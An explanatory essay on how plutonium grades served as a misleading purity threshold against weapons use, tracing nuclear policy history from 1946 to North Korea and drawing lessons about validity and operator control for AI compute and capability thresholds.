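# Reactor-grade and weapons-grade plutonium: a weak purity threshold and its lessons for AI thresholds

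## Plutonium grades, proxies and thresholds

Plutonium is a radioactive metal that forms in the uranium fuel of nuclear reactors. Power stations can use it as fuel, and states have built nuclear weapons from it. Governments and the nuclear industry grade it by composition. The purest material is weapons-grade, and the less pure material that ordinary power stations produce is reactor-grade. Laboratories can measure the difference precisely, but official US assessments concluded that both grades can be used in weapons. For decades, some people treated the difference as a safety boundary because they thought only the purer grade was any use in a bomb.

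Lawmakers and companies now use numbers in a similar way for artificial intelligence (AI). They decide where extra precautions or restrictions apply based on the amount of computation used to develop an AI model, the performance of a computer chip or the results of a test. The long history of plutonium grades shows how such a number can mislead people, which it did for two separate reasons.

### How plutonium gets its grade

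Every plutonium atom has 94 protons, but the number of neutrons varies, and the variants are called isotopes. The number in an isotope's name is the total of its protons and neutrons, so plutonium-239 has 145 neutrons and plutonium-240 has 146. A difference of one neutron hardly affects the metal's chemistry, but it does affect how the nucleus behaves, and therefore how the material performs in reactors and weapons.

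Most of the uranium in reactor fuel is uranium-238. While the reactor runs, splitting nuclei release neutrons, and some uranium-238 atoms absorb one. The US Department of Energy's *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (1997) explains that these atoms quickly decay to plutonium. This is plutonium-239, the isotope weapon makers prefer, and virtually every operating reactor makes some.

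The new plutonium stays in the fuel, where more neutrons strike it. Many of its atoms split and add to the reactor's heat. Others absorb a neutron without splitting and become plutonium-240. This happens in about one impact in three, according to *Plutonium*, a reference page from the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body. Plutonium-240 does not split as readily as plutonium-239, so it builds up, and further absorptions produce even heavier isotopes. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the smaller the share of plutonium-239 becomes. Plutonium from the used fuel of a commercial light-water reactor, the most common type of power reactor, is typically about 53 percent plutonium-239 and 25 percent plutonium-240. Weapon makers regard plutonium-240 as an impurity because it gives off more neutrons and heat than plutonium-239.

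*The United States Plutonium Balance, 1944–2009* (2012), the US Department of Energy's inventory of government stocks, grades plutonium by its percentage of plutonium-240. The department's 1997 assessment used the percentage of plutonium-239 instead.

| Grade | Plutonium-240 (2012 inventory) | Plutonium-239 (1997 assessment) |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade | less than 7 percent | typically about 93 percent |
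| Fuel-grade | 7 to less than 19 percent | 80 to 93 percent |
| Reactor-grade | 19 percent or more | less than 80 percent |

The two scales nearly match, but not exactly, because plutonium also contains other isotopes. The boundaries between grades have varied by source and over time. A US Department of Energy fact sheet defines weapons-grade plutonium as containing "no more than 7 percent" plutonium-240. The World Nuclear Association puts the limit at less than 8 percent, and also cites a US working group that in 2014 used less than 10 percent, measured relative to plutonium-239. Until 1976, American usage had no fuel grade, and everything less pure than weapons-grade counted as reactor-grade. The grades are conventions for sorting stocks, and the metal's properties don't change abruptly at 7 percent or 19 percent.

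Reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium from used fuel, does not change the plutonium's grade. The dominant process, PUREX, separates plutonium from the other elements but leaves its isotope mix as it was, because isotopes of one element behave almost identically in chemical reactions. The fuel's time in the reactor has therefore already fixed the grade. Separating the isotopes from one another would take a different kind of plant. The World Nuclear Association calls such separation "not feasible" for plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. That may be too strong, because in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a facility to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium to weapons-grade, according to the US Department of Energy.

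The grade does measure something, since a government considered such a sum. The department notes that every state that had built plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen to make weapons-grade material for them. The grade is a good guide to what weapon makers prefer, but a safety boundary depends on whether they could make weapons from lower-grade material.

### Thresholds, proxies and operators

A threshold is a value of a measured quantity at which a rule starts or stops applying. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which advised the state on regulating the most advanced AI, gives an example from employment law. The US Fair Labor Standards Act exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping duties. The exemption is meant to spare firms for which the paperwork would be a heavy burden. The law uses revenue because it is easier to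 measure than the burden itself.

Revenue in this case is a proxy. In safety rules, a proxy is a quantity that regulators measure because the hazard itself is hard to measure. The operator is whoever runs the regulated activity, such as the business owner here or a reactor owner, chip designer or AI developer elsewhere. An operator can affect a proxy. For example, an owner who turns away a large order in December may finish the year under $500,000 and stay exempt, though the business is just as able to keep records as it was in November.

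Any threshold loses some accuracy because most risks vary continuously, as the California report points out, while a threshold divides them at one point. When a rule needs a number, its writers will favour whatever they can count. The report sorts the possible measures for AI into four families: properties of the developer, such as its headcount; costs, such as computation; properties of the model, such as test results; and impact, such as the number of users. A developer can estimate computation before training starts, but it can test a model only once the model exists and can count users only after release. A rule about how to train a model safely therefore cannot be based on the number of users.

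Training compute, the most common of these measures in AI law, is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros), but regulators can also designate models below that figure.

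*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for using compute as an initial filter because it correlates with what models can do, developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it, but also calls it an "imperfect proxy for risk". The California report expresses less confidence about verification, since outsiders may need a way to monitor the computing resources a developer uses.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, judged by tests, at which a developer or a law requires stronger protections. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework, for instance, sets one at the point where a model could automate cyberattacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. This is much closer to the hazard than a count of arithmetic operations, but a test score is still a proxy for what a model would do if a real attacker used it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola,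 Ball and colleagues, 2026) also found that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to establish whether a model has crossed a threshold.

### The argument from plutonium

The argument that carries the lesson from plutonium over to AI has four premises.

1. People treated the grade of plutonium as a barrier to weapons.
2. The hazard lay on both sides of the line between the grades.
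3. The operator of a reactor could set the grade.
4. Some AI thresholds share one or both of these weaknesses.

The argument's first premise is that people believed reactor-grade plutonium was unsuitable for bombs. The argument needs this premise because a badly placed threshold does little harm if nobody relies on it. The World Nuclear Association still describes reactor-grade plutonium as "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb", on a page that it has kept up to date into 2026. Further down the same page, it acknowledges that there is "no uncertainty that such material can be made to explode". This trade body's page shows that the view has outlived the official findings against it, but not how widely people held it or whether governments ever acted on it.

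In 1997, the US Department of Energy wrote of weapons-grade, fuel-grade and reactor-grade material that "all of these grades of plutonium can be used to make nuclear weapons." The department accepted that the impure material is less convenient to work with, but treated the inconvenience as a matter of degree. Its *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* also reports a successful 1962 test with plutonium that the department called reactor-grade.

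Reactor operators largely determine the grade of plutonium by choosing when to remove the fuel, because plutonium-240 builds up the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. They remove it early if they want plutonium for weapons, but leave it in longer if they want electricity, because early removal wastes fuel. How freely a power station's owner could change its refuelling schedule, and how soon inspectors would notice, depend on the reactor.

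The claim about AI is the least settled of the four. It is limited to "some" thresholds and "one or both" weaknesses because compute limits, chip limits and capability tests may fail in different ways or, in places, hold up well. Two papers give grounds for examining it. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a single compute figure is a poor guide to where the hazard lies, because it produces false negatives (harmful systems below the threshold) and false positives (large systems that have nothing to do with weapons). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues that companies can lower the figure themselves through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one. A company can then reach comparable abilities with far less compute and may stay under the threshold.

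### Validity and operator control

These two complaints concern validity, which is whether the hazard differs between the two sides of a threshold, and operator control, which is whether the regulated party can set the measured value by its own choices. Plutonium grades did badly on both, which makes the two failures easy to confuse. Imagining the history with only one of them helps to tell them apart.

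If reactor-grade plutonium had been useless in weapons, the line between the grades would have been valid, and people would have been right to worry only about the purer material. But a reactor owner could still have obtained that material by removing fuel early, so a promise that the reactor was only for electricity would have been no more reliable than the owner's refuelling habits.

Suppose that reactor-grade plutonium were as usable in weapons as the US government says it is, but that every power reactor produced impure plutonium whatever its owners did. Nobody could manipulate the grade, but the barrier would still fail, because the impure plutonium could itself be used in weapons.

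Evidence about a threshold's validity therefore does not settle the question of operator control, or vice versa. Judging validity requires comparing the hazard above and below the line. For plutonium, that meant asking weapons laboratories, and for AI it means studying what models on either side can do. Operator control depends on who makes which decisions, what alternatives they have and what each would cost them. More accurate measurement would not help with either question. Measuring the isotopes in a plutonium sample to the third decimal place would not show whether a bomb maker could use it or who had chosen the refuelling date.

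Operators can change the measured number without acting in bad faith. An electricity company that leaves fuel in its reactor for as long as is economical sets the grade of its plutonium without considering weapons. An AI developer that finds a cheaper way to train its models lowers its training compute, and may fall below a legal threshold when it was only trying to save money. Training compute no longer tracks the hazard in that case either, and a regulator who looked only for cheating would miss the problem.

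A threshold can also become less valid over time. AI methods change quickly, whereas plutonium's isotopes behave as they did in 1945. According to Epoch AI's *Three Issues Undermining Compute-Based AI Policies*, total training compute was a fairly reliable guide to ability when 90 to 99 percent of it went to pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Developers have since come to rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and further training in reasoning, and Epoch AI finds that the simple relationship has been breaking down. A compute threshold might have been reasonably valid when a legislature adopted it and much less so two years later, even if no developer had tried to avoid it.

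A rule can work well even when the operator controls the measured quantity. US law limits the lead in accessible parts of children's products to 100 parts per million. The manufacturer has complete control over that figure, and the limit works because the way to meet it is to remove the lead, which is what poisons the child. Control becomes a weakness when the operator can change the number without changing the hazard, as a developer does when it distils a dangerous ability into a model with a smaller compute total. Plutonium posed the opposite problem, because the reactor owner's choices could move the material into the grade that everyone agreed was dangerous.

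## Whether impure plutonium was ever a barrier to weapons

The hope of making plutonium safe by making it impure is almost as old as the atomic bomb. In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the US Secretary of State appointed a committee under Dean Acheson to study how governments might control atomic energy. The committee gave the technical work to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, and their report became known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

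### The hope of denatured plutonium

The consultants' plan depended on a line between dangerous and safe activities. In *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous ones, including uranium mines and the reactors that make plutonium, while nations and private companies could do the rest under licence. An activity counted as safe if it could not physically contribute to a weapon, whatever its operators intended and even with very little supervision.

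Denaturing was a way to class more nuclear activities as safe. Distillers denature alcohol by adding a substance that makes it undrinkable but still lets it burn. The nuclear equivalent was to mix plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope of the same element, making it unsuitable for explosives but still useful in reactors. Ordinary chemistry could not remove the added isotope. The consultants wrote that unless someone removed it, the mixture would be unusable for effective explosives "by any methods we now know".

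Plutonium-240 builds up in a power reactor's fuel as the reactor runs, so anyone who believed denaturing worked could regard reactor-grade plutonium as already denatured.

The consultants acknowledged that a country could remove the added isotope, though it would need a complex plant and considerable skill. They also said that new kinds of weapon might, in principle, one day make denatured material usable. They gave this possibility as an example of why someone would have to keep reviewing the line between safe and dangerous activities, which they warned "will not stay fixed".

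The consultants also combined denaturing with other protections. They considered small research reactors safe because the material inside was denatured and there was too little of it to make a bomb. Power reactors would hold more, so the consultants considered them less clearly safe and wanted some supervision of how owners designed, built and ran them. The denatured fuel could come only from plants run by the international authority.

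The State Department published the report on 28 March 1946, and public discussion soon overstated what its consultants had claimed for denaturing. To clear up the misunderstanding, General Leslie Groves, who had directed the wartime bomb project, called together twelve of its scientists, including Oppenheimer, Hans Bethe and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. Their statement appeared on 9 April in the US Department of State's *State Department response to questions of atomic material* (1946). The scientists denied that "a system of control based solely on denaturing could provide adequate safety". They expected denaturing to help as part of the wider plan, but would not count on it for even a year's delay unless there was reasonable assurance that nobody had a plant for separating isotopes.

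They added that in some cases denaturing would make weapons much less effective but not impossible. They did not name the materials, because the technical facts were secret. The US government later said that plutonium was one of these materials.

### Who went on relying on impurity

Governments never created the international authority, so the protections that the consultants had proposed to accompany denaturing were never put in place. The belief that impure plutonium was harmless persisted anyway.

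The question mattered most in the 1970s, when the nuclear industry expected to reprocess used fuel on a large scale, separating out the plutonium to burn again in reactors. The arms-control specialist Spurgeon Keeny wrote in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)* that the conventional wisdom at the time was that reprocessing was indispensable to a plentiful supply of cheap nuclear power. The plan would have made separated reactor-grade plutonium an ordinary commercial product. Anyone who thought its impurity made it useless in bombs had less reason to worry about this.

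Victor Gilinsky, a member of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attacked the reassurance that reactor-grade plutonium is unsuitable for weapons in a speech at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which a magazine printed in February 1977. He called it an "old notion, recently revived in certain quarters", according to extracts in CCNR's *Findings on Plutonium*, a collection by a Canadian group critical of nuclear power. In 1978 and 1979, ministers or prime ministers in at least three technologically advanced countries still made this claim. The World Nuclear Association still describes the material as "entirely unsuitable" for a bomb.

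People in authority therefore did treat impurity as a barrier. It is harder to tell how far the belief guided their decisions, because a government that wanted reprocessing for its energy supply might have gone ahead anyway and used the purity argument to answer critics.

### India's test and the American change of policy

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device, which it described as peaceful. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021), India had used its programme for breeder reactors, which produce more fuel than they consume, as civilian cover, and had obtained a reprocessing plant that then served its weapons programme.

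India had made weapons-grade plutonium, so its test provided no new evidence about impure plutonium. But the test showed that a country could acquire the means to separate plutonium for a stated civilian purpose and then use them to make a bomb. American officials turned their attention to reprocessing plants. The United States brought the main nuclear exporters together in London in April 1975, prohibited exports of reprocessing technology, and opposed reprocessing in South Korea and Taiwan.

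President Gerald Ford set out a broader policy on 28 October 1976. In the White House's *Nuclear Policy Statement* (1976), he said "the root of the problem" was that the plutonium formed in power stations can also be used in explosives once separated. He did not distinguish between grades there. He announced that the United States would not go ahead with reprocessing unless there was sound reason to think that the world could overcome the risk of spreading weapons. He also asked all countries to stop transferring reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. Before the statement, the government's energy agency had planned its programmes assuming that reprocessing would proceed.

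Ford spoke five days before a presidential election. According to a history published by the American broadcaster PBS, his opponent, Jimmy Carter, had already promised in San Diego on 25 September to stop the Barnwell reprocessing plant, then under construction in South Carolina, until the country needed it and it was safe. Electoral calculation played some part. *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002) traces Carter's opposition to reprocessing partly to his wish for credibility with environmentalists.

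Carter won, and on 7 April 1977 he announced that the United States would "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing of plutonium. People often call this deferral a ban. Carter (1977), in *Presidential Documents*, also refused federal encouragement or money for Barnwell and redirected research towards fuel cycles that gave no direct access to weapons-usable material. President Ronald Reagan reversed the policy in 1981, but commercial reprocessing did not return. Clements (2024), who directs a campaign group that opposes reprocessing, attributes this in *Tribute to Jimmy Carter* to financial and technical obstacles.

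The change of policy shows that by 1976 the American government did not regard the impurity as protection, whatever ministers abroad were saying. Two presidents from opposing parties treated power-station plutonium as weapons material and were willing to disrupt the nuclear industry's plans because of it. The government also had evidence for this view that it had not yet made public.

### The 1962 test

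In 1962 the United States set off an underground nuclear explosion in Nevada using reactor-grade plutonium instead of the usual weapons-grade material. Officials wanted to find out whether such plutonium could be used in an explosive, and the US Department of Energy reports that the test succeeded. The government kept the test secret until July 1977, when it declassified only the fact that it had taken place. Ford and Carter had both already set out their policies by then, Carter three months earlier.

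On 27 June 1994, Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released more details of the reactor-grade test, along with information about other parts of the nuclear weapons programme. Chemical and Engineering News' *New details on nuclear weapons program bared* lists the test alongside topics such as radiation experiments on people. The department now gave an upper limit for the size of the explosion and said the plutonium came from the United Kingdom under a 1958 defence agreement. It said it was releasing the information to make the public more aware of the risks from plutonium that reprocessing plants separate from commercial fuel.

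The department withheld the exact size of the explosion, the amount of plutonium and its isotopic composition, saying that such details could help countries seeking weapons. The government also hasn't identified which of its 1962 tests this was. The secrecy is understandable, but without the composition an outsider can't tell which side of the present line the material falls on.

The department combined the result of this explosion with its records of other nuclear tests and its ability to predict how weapons behave, and concluded that reactor-grade plutonium can be made into weapons. Outsiders cannot inspect most of the other evidence either.

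### A change of labels

The missing figure matters more because the meaning of "reactor-grade" has changed. In 1962 the label covered all plutonium with more than 7 percent plutonium-240. In the 1970s, American officials added the fuel grade and raised the minimum for reactor-grade to 19 percent. A sample with 12 percent plutonium-240 would have been reactor-grade in 1962 but would be fuel-grade now.

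Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium...*, notes that the department acknowledged the older definition when it described the test but did not say which definition it was using. Several writers have therefore estimated the plutonium's Pu-240 content.

The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office's *Plutonium Isotopics*, from the late 1990s, repeats suggestions that the plutonium used in the test would now count as fuel-grade, and was probably nearer the weapons-grade end of that range. It cites a French government publication of 1996. According to Jones, the office later raised its estimate. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, also thought that the material was fuel-grade. Pellaud (2002) asked whether plutonium from different reactors should be put in different categories, and the test was part of his larger argument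 about how worried people should be about each kind.

| Source of the estimate | Plutonium-240 in the 1962 material | Label in 1962 | Label now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pellaud | 12 percent | Reactor-grade | Fuel-grade |
| World Nuclear Association | about 13 to 14 percent | Reactor-grade | Fuel-grade |
| Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office, revised in 2006 | 14 to 18 percent | Reactor-grade | Fuel-grade |
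| Jones | 20 to 23 percent | Reactor-grade | Reactor-grade |

The first three estimates come from Jones's survey of the dispute. He worked out the second from the association's statement that the material was about 85 percent plutonium-239. All four estimates fit the department's description of the test if the department was using "reactor-grade" as it was defined in 1962, but only Jones's fits if it was using the present definition.

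### What the test material probably was

Alexander DeVolpi, a retired reactor physicist from Argonne National Laboratory, has argued against the department's position for decades. In a 2015 essay for a newsletter of the American Physical Society, he argued that the plutonium in the 1962 test might have been fuel-grade or purer, and that the government might have overstated the test's success. He found the secrecy suspicious because the government has published much fuller details of many other tests. He thought that releasing the missing facts would probably discourage countries from trying to make weapons from civilian plutonium, because the facts would show how hard it is.

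DeVolpi writes that Britain tested reactor-grade plutonium in Australia in 1953, found the results unacceptable and never built weapons from it. He says the material was 87 to 91 percent plutonium-239, which would make it fuel-grade by the current definition. He therefore uses the old label for a test that suggests impure plutonium is unsuitable for weapons, but questions that label when a test suggests otherwise.

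Jones, who wrote his reply for the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an American research group, tries to work out the composition from historical records. He starts by asking why the United States, which had eight plutonium production reactors, would request plutonium from Britain. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its Hanford plant in Washington State for plutonium containing 20 percent plutonium-240. Hanford had never made anything so impure. Its fuel kept failing, and it gave up after nearly two years, having reached only 15 percent. Plutonium with 20 percent plutonium-240 was so scarce in 1959 that military officials claimed a small batch that Hanford had been expecting for research.

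J. Carson Mark, who headed the theoretical division at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1947 to 1972, said in 1993 that the test had used plutonium with the highest plutonium-240 content available. Since the United States already had material at 15 percent, Jones reasons from Mark's statement that the British plutonium must have been well above that. Britain was trying out fuel for its new civilian power stations at the time, and Jones infers from published records that some of this fuel would have contained plutonium with 20 to 23 percent plutonium-240, just over the present threshold for reactor-grade.

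This case is better documented than the competing ones. Pellaud's figure of 12 percent rests on a private communication from a source he did not name, and an earlier version of DeVolpi's argument also relied on a personal communication. Jones's conclusion is still an inference. It assumes that Mark's memory was accurate some thirty years later and that the Americans received the most impure plutonium Britain had. The plutonium was probably reactor-grade by today's definition, but only the withheld figure could settle the question.

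The answer matters less than the intensity of the dispute suggests. Jones points out that a test at 15 percent could have checked the government's calculations about impure plutonium as well as one at 20 percent. He also concedes that today's power reactors discharge plutonium significantly less pure than even his own estimate for the 1962 material, and that nobody has tested such plutonium in a weapon. On either account, the official view of typical modern reactor-grade plutonium depends on calculation and on experience with other material, and there is no decisive public experiment for a reader who distrusts the department.

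### The 1997 assessment

The US Department of Energy made the fullest official statement on this question in January 1997, in its *Nonproliferation and arms control assessment of weapons-usable fissile material storage*. The assessment compared options for storing or disposing of plutonium that the American government no longer needed for weapons. If impurity had been a reliable barrier, officials could have made this surplus unusable in weapons just by lowering its grade.

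The department rejected that idea. It found that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" could be used in a weapon, including all three grades. The one realistic exception was nearly pure plutonium-238, which gives off so much heat that international inspectors exempt material consisting mostly of it.

The US Department of Energy also judged that "unsophisticated proliferators", as well as advanced nuclear powers, might be able to use the impure material in weapons. It considered the theft of separated plutonium of either grade a grave security risk. It thought the main disadvantage of reactor-grade plutonium was the extra complexity of designing, making and handling the weapons, which would add time and expense but would not prevent its use.

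Some engineers reject even this. DeVolpi cites a 2011 book by G. Kessler, a retired scientist from the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in Germany, who concluded that the heat from plutonium in typical modern reactor fuel rules it out for weapons. Unlike the argument over labels, this claim directly challenges the official finding, because it would put a real limit somewhere within the reactor-grade range. Jones replies that such analyses are flawed. The department had already considered heat in 1997 and did not regard it as a significant obstacle. It also had test records that a civilian scientist could not see. That is a reason to give its judgement more weight, but it also means outsiders cannot check how the department reached that judgement.

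American weapon designers held the official view before the public learned of the 1962 test. In 1976 one of them, Robert Selden, called the concept of denatured plutonium (plutonium unsuitable for explosives) "fallacious", as Jones reports. Groves's scientists had been less dismissive thirty years earlier, when they thought denaturing helpful but insufficient.

### Usable and desirable

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from two meanings of "usable". A government official may call plutonium usable if someone could make it explode destructively, while a general wants a weapon that works as intended every time, survives years in storage and does not endanger the people who look after it. DeVolpi judges reactor-grade plutonium by the general's standard. He complains that the vague phrase "weapons usable" lets officials avoid saying how good the weapons would be. In an earlier essay, he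 described the long dispute as one about semantic differences.

He has a point about the phrase, because it covers everything from a crude device to a modern warhead, and a reader could easily think a military would be equally happy with either grade. But he accepts that a state or a smaller group might in theory be able to set off a destructive explosion with reactor-grade plutonium. He considers it highly unlikely that such a group could improvise one, which is a claim about probability and skill.

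George Stanford, another retired Argonne physicist and DeVolpi's co-author on an earlier book about nuclear secrecy, took a similar position in *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor Grade Plutonium*, written with Gerald Marsh, a former defence consultant (Marsh and Stanford, 2006). They did not dispute the grade of the 1962 material. They accepted that the test had arguably confirmed that an explosion was possible, but denied that it showed reactor-grade plutonium to be "an acceptable material for building nuclear weapons". They argued that a country able to develop modern weapons would find it much simpler to make weapons-grade plutonium.

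Marsh and Stanford were writing in favour of reprocessing, and Stanford had helped to develop a reactor designed to use recycled fuel. They had reason to call impure plutonium harmless if they believed it, but they wrote that inspectors must safeguard it because it can explode. They also thought that terrorists would struggle to build a bomb "even with weapons-grade plutonium". Impurity would make the task harder, in their view, but much of the difficulty would come from the engineering with either grade.

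The critics' best evidence is that every state with plutonium weapons by 1997 had chosen weapons-grade material. The American stockpile reflects the same preference. In September 1994, about 85 percent of the government's plutonium was weapons-grade and little more than 1 percent was reactor-grade, according to the US Department of Energy. In the 1980s, the United States considered spending billions of dollars on purification, which DeVolpi takes as further proof that impure plutonium is poor weapons material.

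Such decisions show what states prefer when they have a choice. The United States had reactors built to produce weapons-grade plutonium, so it didn't need a worse material. The department explained that using reactor-grade plutonium would have required large spending on remote manufacturing to protect workers, and would have raised concerns about military personnel's exposure to radiation. American law also forbids the military to use plutonium from licensed commercial reactors. These reasons would lead a country to avoid reactor-grade plutonium even if it worked well in a bomb.

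Better evidence of a limit would be a case in which a government wanted a bomb, had only reactor-grade plutonium and gave up for that reason. DeVolpi, Marsh and Stanford offer no such case. The department thought that a state or group without ready access to weapons-grade material might well use reactor-grade plutonium, and concluded that the possibility "cannot be discounted". The line between the grades reflects what weapon makers prefer, and a country in a hurry or with few options might use the less pure material.

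The preference for purer plutonium still matters in practice. The Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office complained that the long argument over whether reactor-grade plutonium was usable in weapons had distracted people from the material a would-be bomb maker would want most. The office did not claim that reactor-grade plutonium was unusable. It wanted inspectors to watch plutonium near weapons-grade more closely, without relaxing their controls on the rest.

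## How refuelling decisions set the grade

Power stations normally produce impure plutonium because their owners lose money if they remove fuel early. But if a government wants purer plutonium and will cover the loss, many power reactors can supply it. British ministers explained this to Parliament in 1958, when they wanted some of the country's first civil nuclear power stations to be able to make it.

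British ministers explained this to Parliament in 1958, when they wanted some of the country's first civil nuclear power stations to have that ability.

### Electricity and plutonium in Britain

Taylor's *August 27, 1956* (2016) calls Calder Hall, in north-west England, the world's first true nuclear power station. It traces the plant to Britain's 1947 decision to build atomic weapons, which required plutonium because the country could not yet enrich uranium. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Calder Hall nuclear power station* describes electricity as "a sideline" for the plant. Calder Hall began making plutonium for weapons in 1956, and Chapelcross, a similar station in Scotland, followed in 1958. Both also supplied the national grid. A single plant reprocessed their fuel and the fuel from civil power stations, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom's Defence Nuclear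 Weapons Programme*, which acknowledges that military and civil work were not clearly separated in the early years.

The government had promised a clearer separation for the civil stations that came next, and its 1955 plan assumed that all their plutonium would go to civil uses. Then, on 24 June 1958, the minister Reginald Maudling announced that the Central Electricity Generating Board, the public body responsible for the stations, had agreed to modify the design of three stations. According to Hansard (1958), the official record of Parliament, he said the change would allow military plutonium to be extracted "should the need arise". He called it insurance, and said that any other way of providing it would be extremely expensive.

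Arthur Palmer, an opposition member of Parliament, objected to the decision, and Hansard for 11 July records his debate with Sir Ian Horobin, a junior minister at the Ministry of Power. Horobin said that the reactors would use exactly the same fuel and work in the same way, but staff would change the fuel more often. The extra machinery needed for this cost less than 1 percent of the cost of each station. He added that nothing would prevent Hinkley Point, the first station on the list, from becoming almost entirely "a plutonium factory" while some of its fuel stayed in for longer.

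Operators did not have the same freedom at every station. Horobin said that engineers could not modify Berkeley and Bradwell, the first two civil stations, but that Hunterston in Scotland needed no modification. The difference came from earlier design decisions unrelated to weapons.

Palmer also asked about the running costs, which engineers had told him would rise by £12 million to £15 million a year for a station operated this way. Horobin would not confirm or deny the figure, but promised that the government would compensate the electricity board by adjusting the price it received for its used fuel. The board would then have no financial reason to leave the fuel in the reactor for longer. Palmer worried that foreign buyers would no longer know what a British nuclear power station cost to run, because its accounts would reflect military needs.

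Maudling said on 1 August, according to Hansard, that whether the stations would ever make military plutonium was "for decision later", so modifying them gave ministers that option without committing them to use it. By June 1959 the government had a new agreement with the United States, had reassessed its supplies, and had limited the modification to Hinkley Point (Hansard, 1959).

The electricity board could not have made weapons material by itself. Horobin pointed out in a written answer in Hansard that the stations' product would be useless to the military until the Atomic Energy Authority had processed it.

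### What a sample can and cannot show

A laboratory can estimate how long fuel spent in a reactor by measuring the isotopes in a sample of its plutonium. The estimate helps to check an operator's account of what it has done, but is much less useful for predicting what the operator will do with the next load.

An inspector who sampled the used fuel at Hinkley Point could have correctly found reactor-grade plutonium even though the station had the machinery to make a purer grade. To judge whether the station could be used that way, the inspector would have had to examine its equipment and its owner's access to fresh fuel and reprocessing.

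Britain's stocks show that a reactor's purpose can be only loosely connected to the grade of its plutonium. In 1998 the government said that most of its defence plutonium came from Calder Hall, Chapelcross and the two Windscale piles, which were earlier military reactors (Hansard, 1998). Figures from the UK Ministry of Defence imply that more than half of this stock was not weapons-grade. Reactors that supplied the weapons programme therefore very probably made both weapons-grade and other plutonium. The government refused to publish the exact isotopic composition, citing national security.

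The two stations also changed roles while their reactors stayed the same. In 1985 a defence minister said they were "maintained to meet any defence requirements" (Hansard, 1985). Britain announced in April 1995 that it had stopped producing plutonium for explosives, and Calder Hall came under European inspection while continuing to generate electricity. A sample of its older fuel would not have revealed the change of policy.

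### Refuelling that outsiders can see

How easily outsiders would notice a change in refuelling depends on the type of reactor. Operators must shut down and open a light-water reactor to replace its fuel. The station then stops sending electricity to the grid and releases much less warm water, so a neighbour, a grid company or a satellite analyst may notice if this happens earlier than expected.

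Some other reactors can be refuelled while they are running, including Canada's CANDU design and the similar heavy-water reactors that India uses for most of its nuclear electricity. Their operators replace a little fuel at a time. An outside observer would probably see nothing unusual if they replaced it faster, which is why inspectors want equipment inside the plant.

Shutdowns can be informative even where inspectors have no access. North Korea has shut out the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors the country's main nuclear site, Yongbyon, remotely. In June 2025 the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, reported that the site's small plutonium-producing reactor was probably in its seventh operating cycle, according to UN News (2025). Analysts can count cycles to work out when the operator has had an opportunity to unload fuel, but not how much fuel came out or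 what grade of plutonium was in it. A reactor may also stop for repairs.

### India's reactors outside inspection

The possible uses of power reactors became an issue in negotiations over nuclear trade between the United States and India, which already had nuclear weapons. In return for access to civil nuclear technology, India agreed to separate its civil facilities from its military ones and let the IAEA inspect the civil ones. In its March 2006 plan, it offered eight more power reactors for inspection, which would bring the total to 14 of a possible 22, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). India kept eight heavy-water reactors off the list.

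In *Indo-US Nuclear Agreement and IAEA Safeguards*, Ramachandran explained why the separation looked easy to outsiders. India's weapons-grade plutonium came mainly from two research reactors, Cirus and Dhruva, and he wrote that using reactor-grade plutonium in weapons made no sense. So it seemed that India could declare every power station civil.

That reasoning treats the grade as a fixed property of power stations. It works if India keeps running them only for electricity, but the government could change that policy. With heavy-water reactors, outsiders would see little sign of the change. Critics of the agreement thought India had left the eight reactors out to enlarge its arsenal. They also argued that importing uranium for the inspected power stations would free India's own uranium to make weapons material elsewhere. This could happen without any change in how the power stations refuelled.

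The list of uninspected reactors shows that the Indian government wanted to keep some power stations outside IAEA inspection, whatever grade of plutonium they were producing at the time, but not that it intended to make weapons-grade plutonium in them.

### Light-water reactors for North Korea

In October 1994 the United States and North Korea made the Agreed Framework, which relied partly on the differences between reactor types. North Korea promised to stop running and building reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons. In exchange, the United States would organise an international consortium to build it two large light-water reactors.

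*Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1996), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the official reasons for the swap. Fuel normally stays longer in a light-water power reactor, and the State Department said this made the plutonium more dangerous to handle and less predictable in a bomb. Officials also considered North Korea's own reactors especially suited to making weapons material. Those reactors were reportedly not connected to a power grid, so it was unconvincing to say they were built for electricity.

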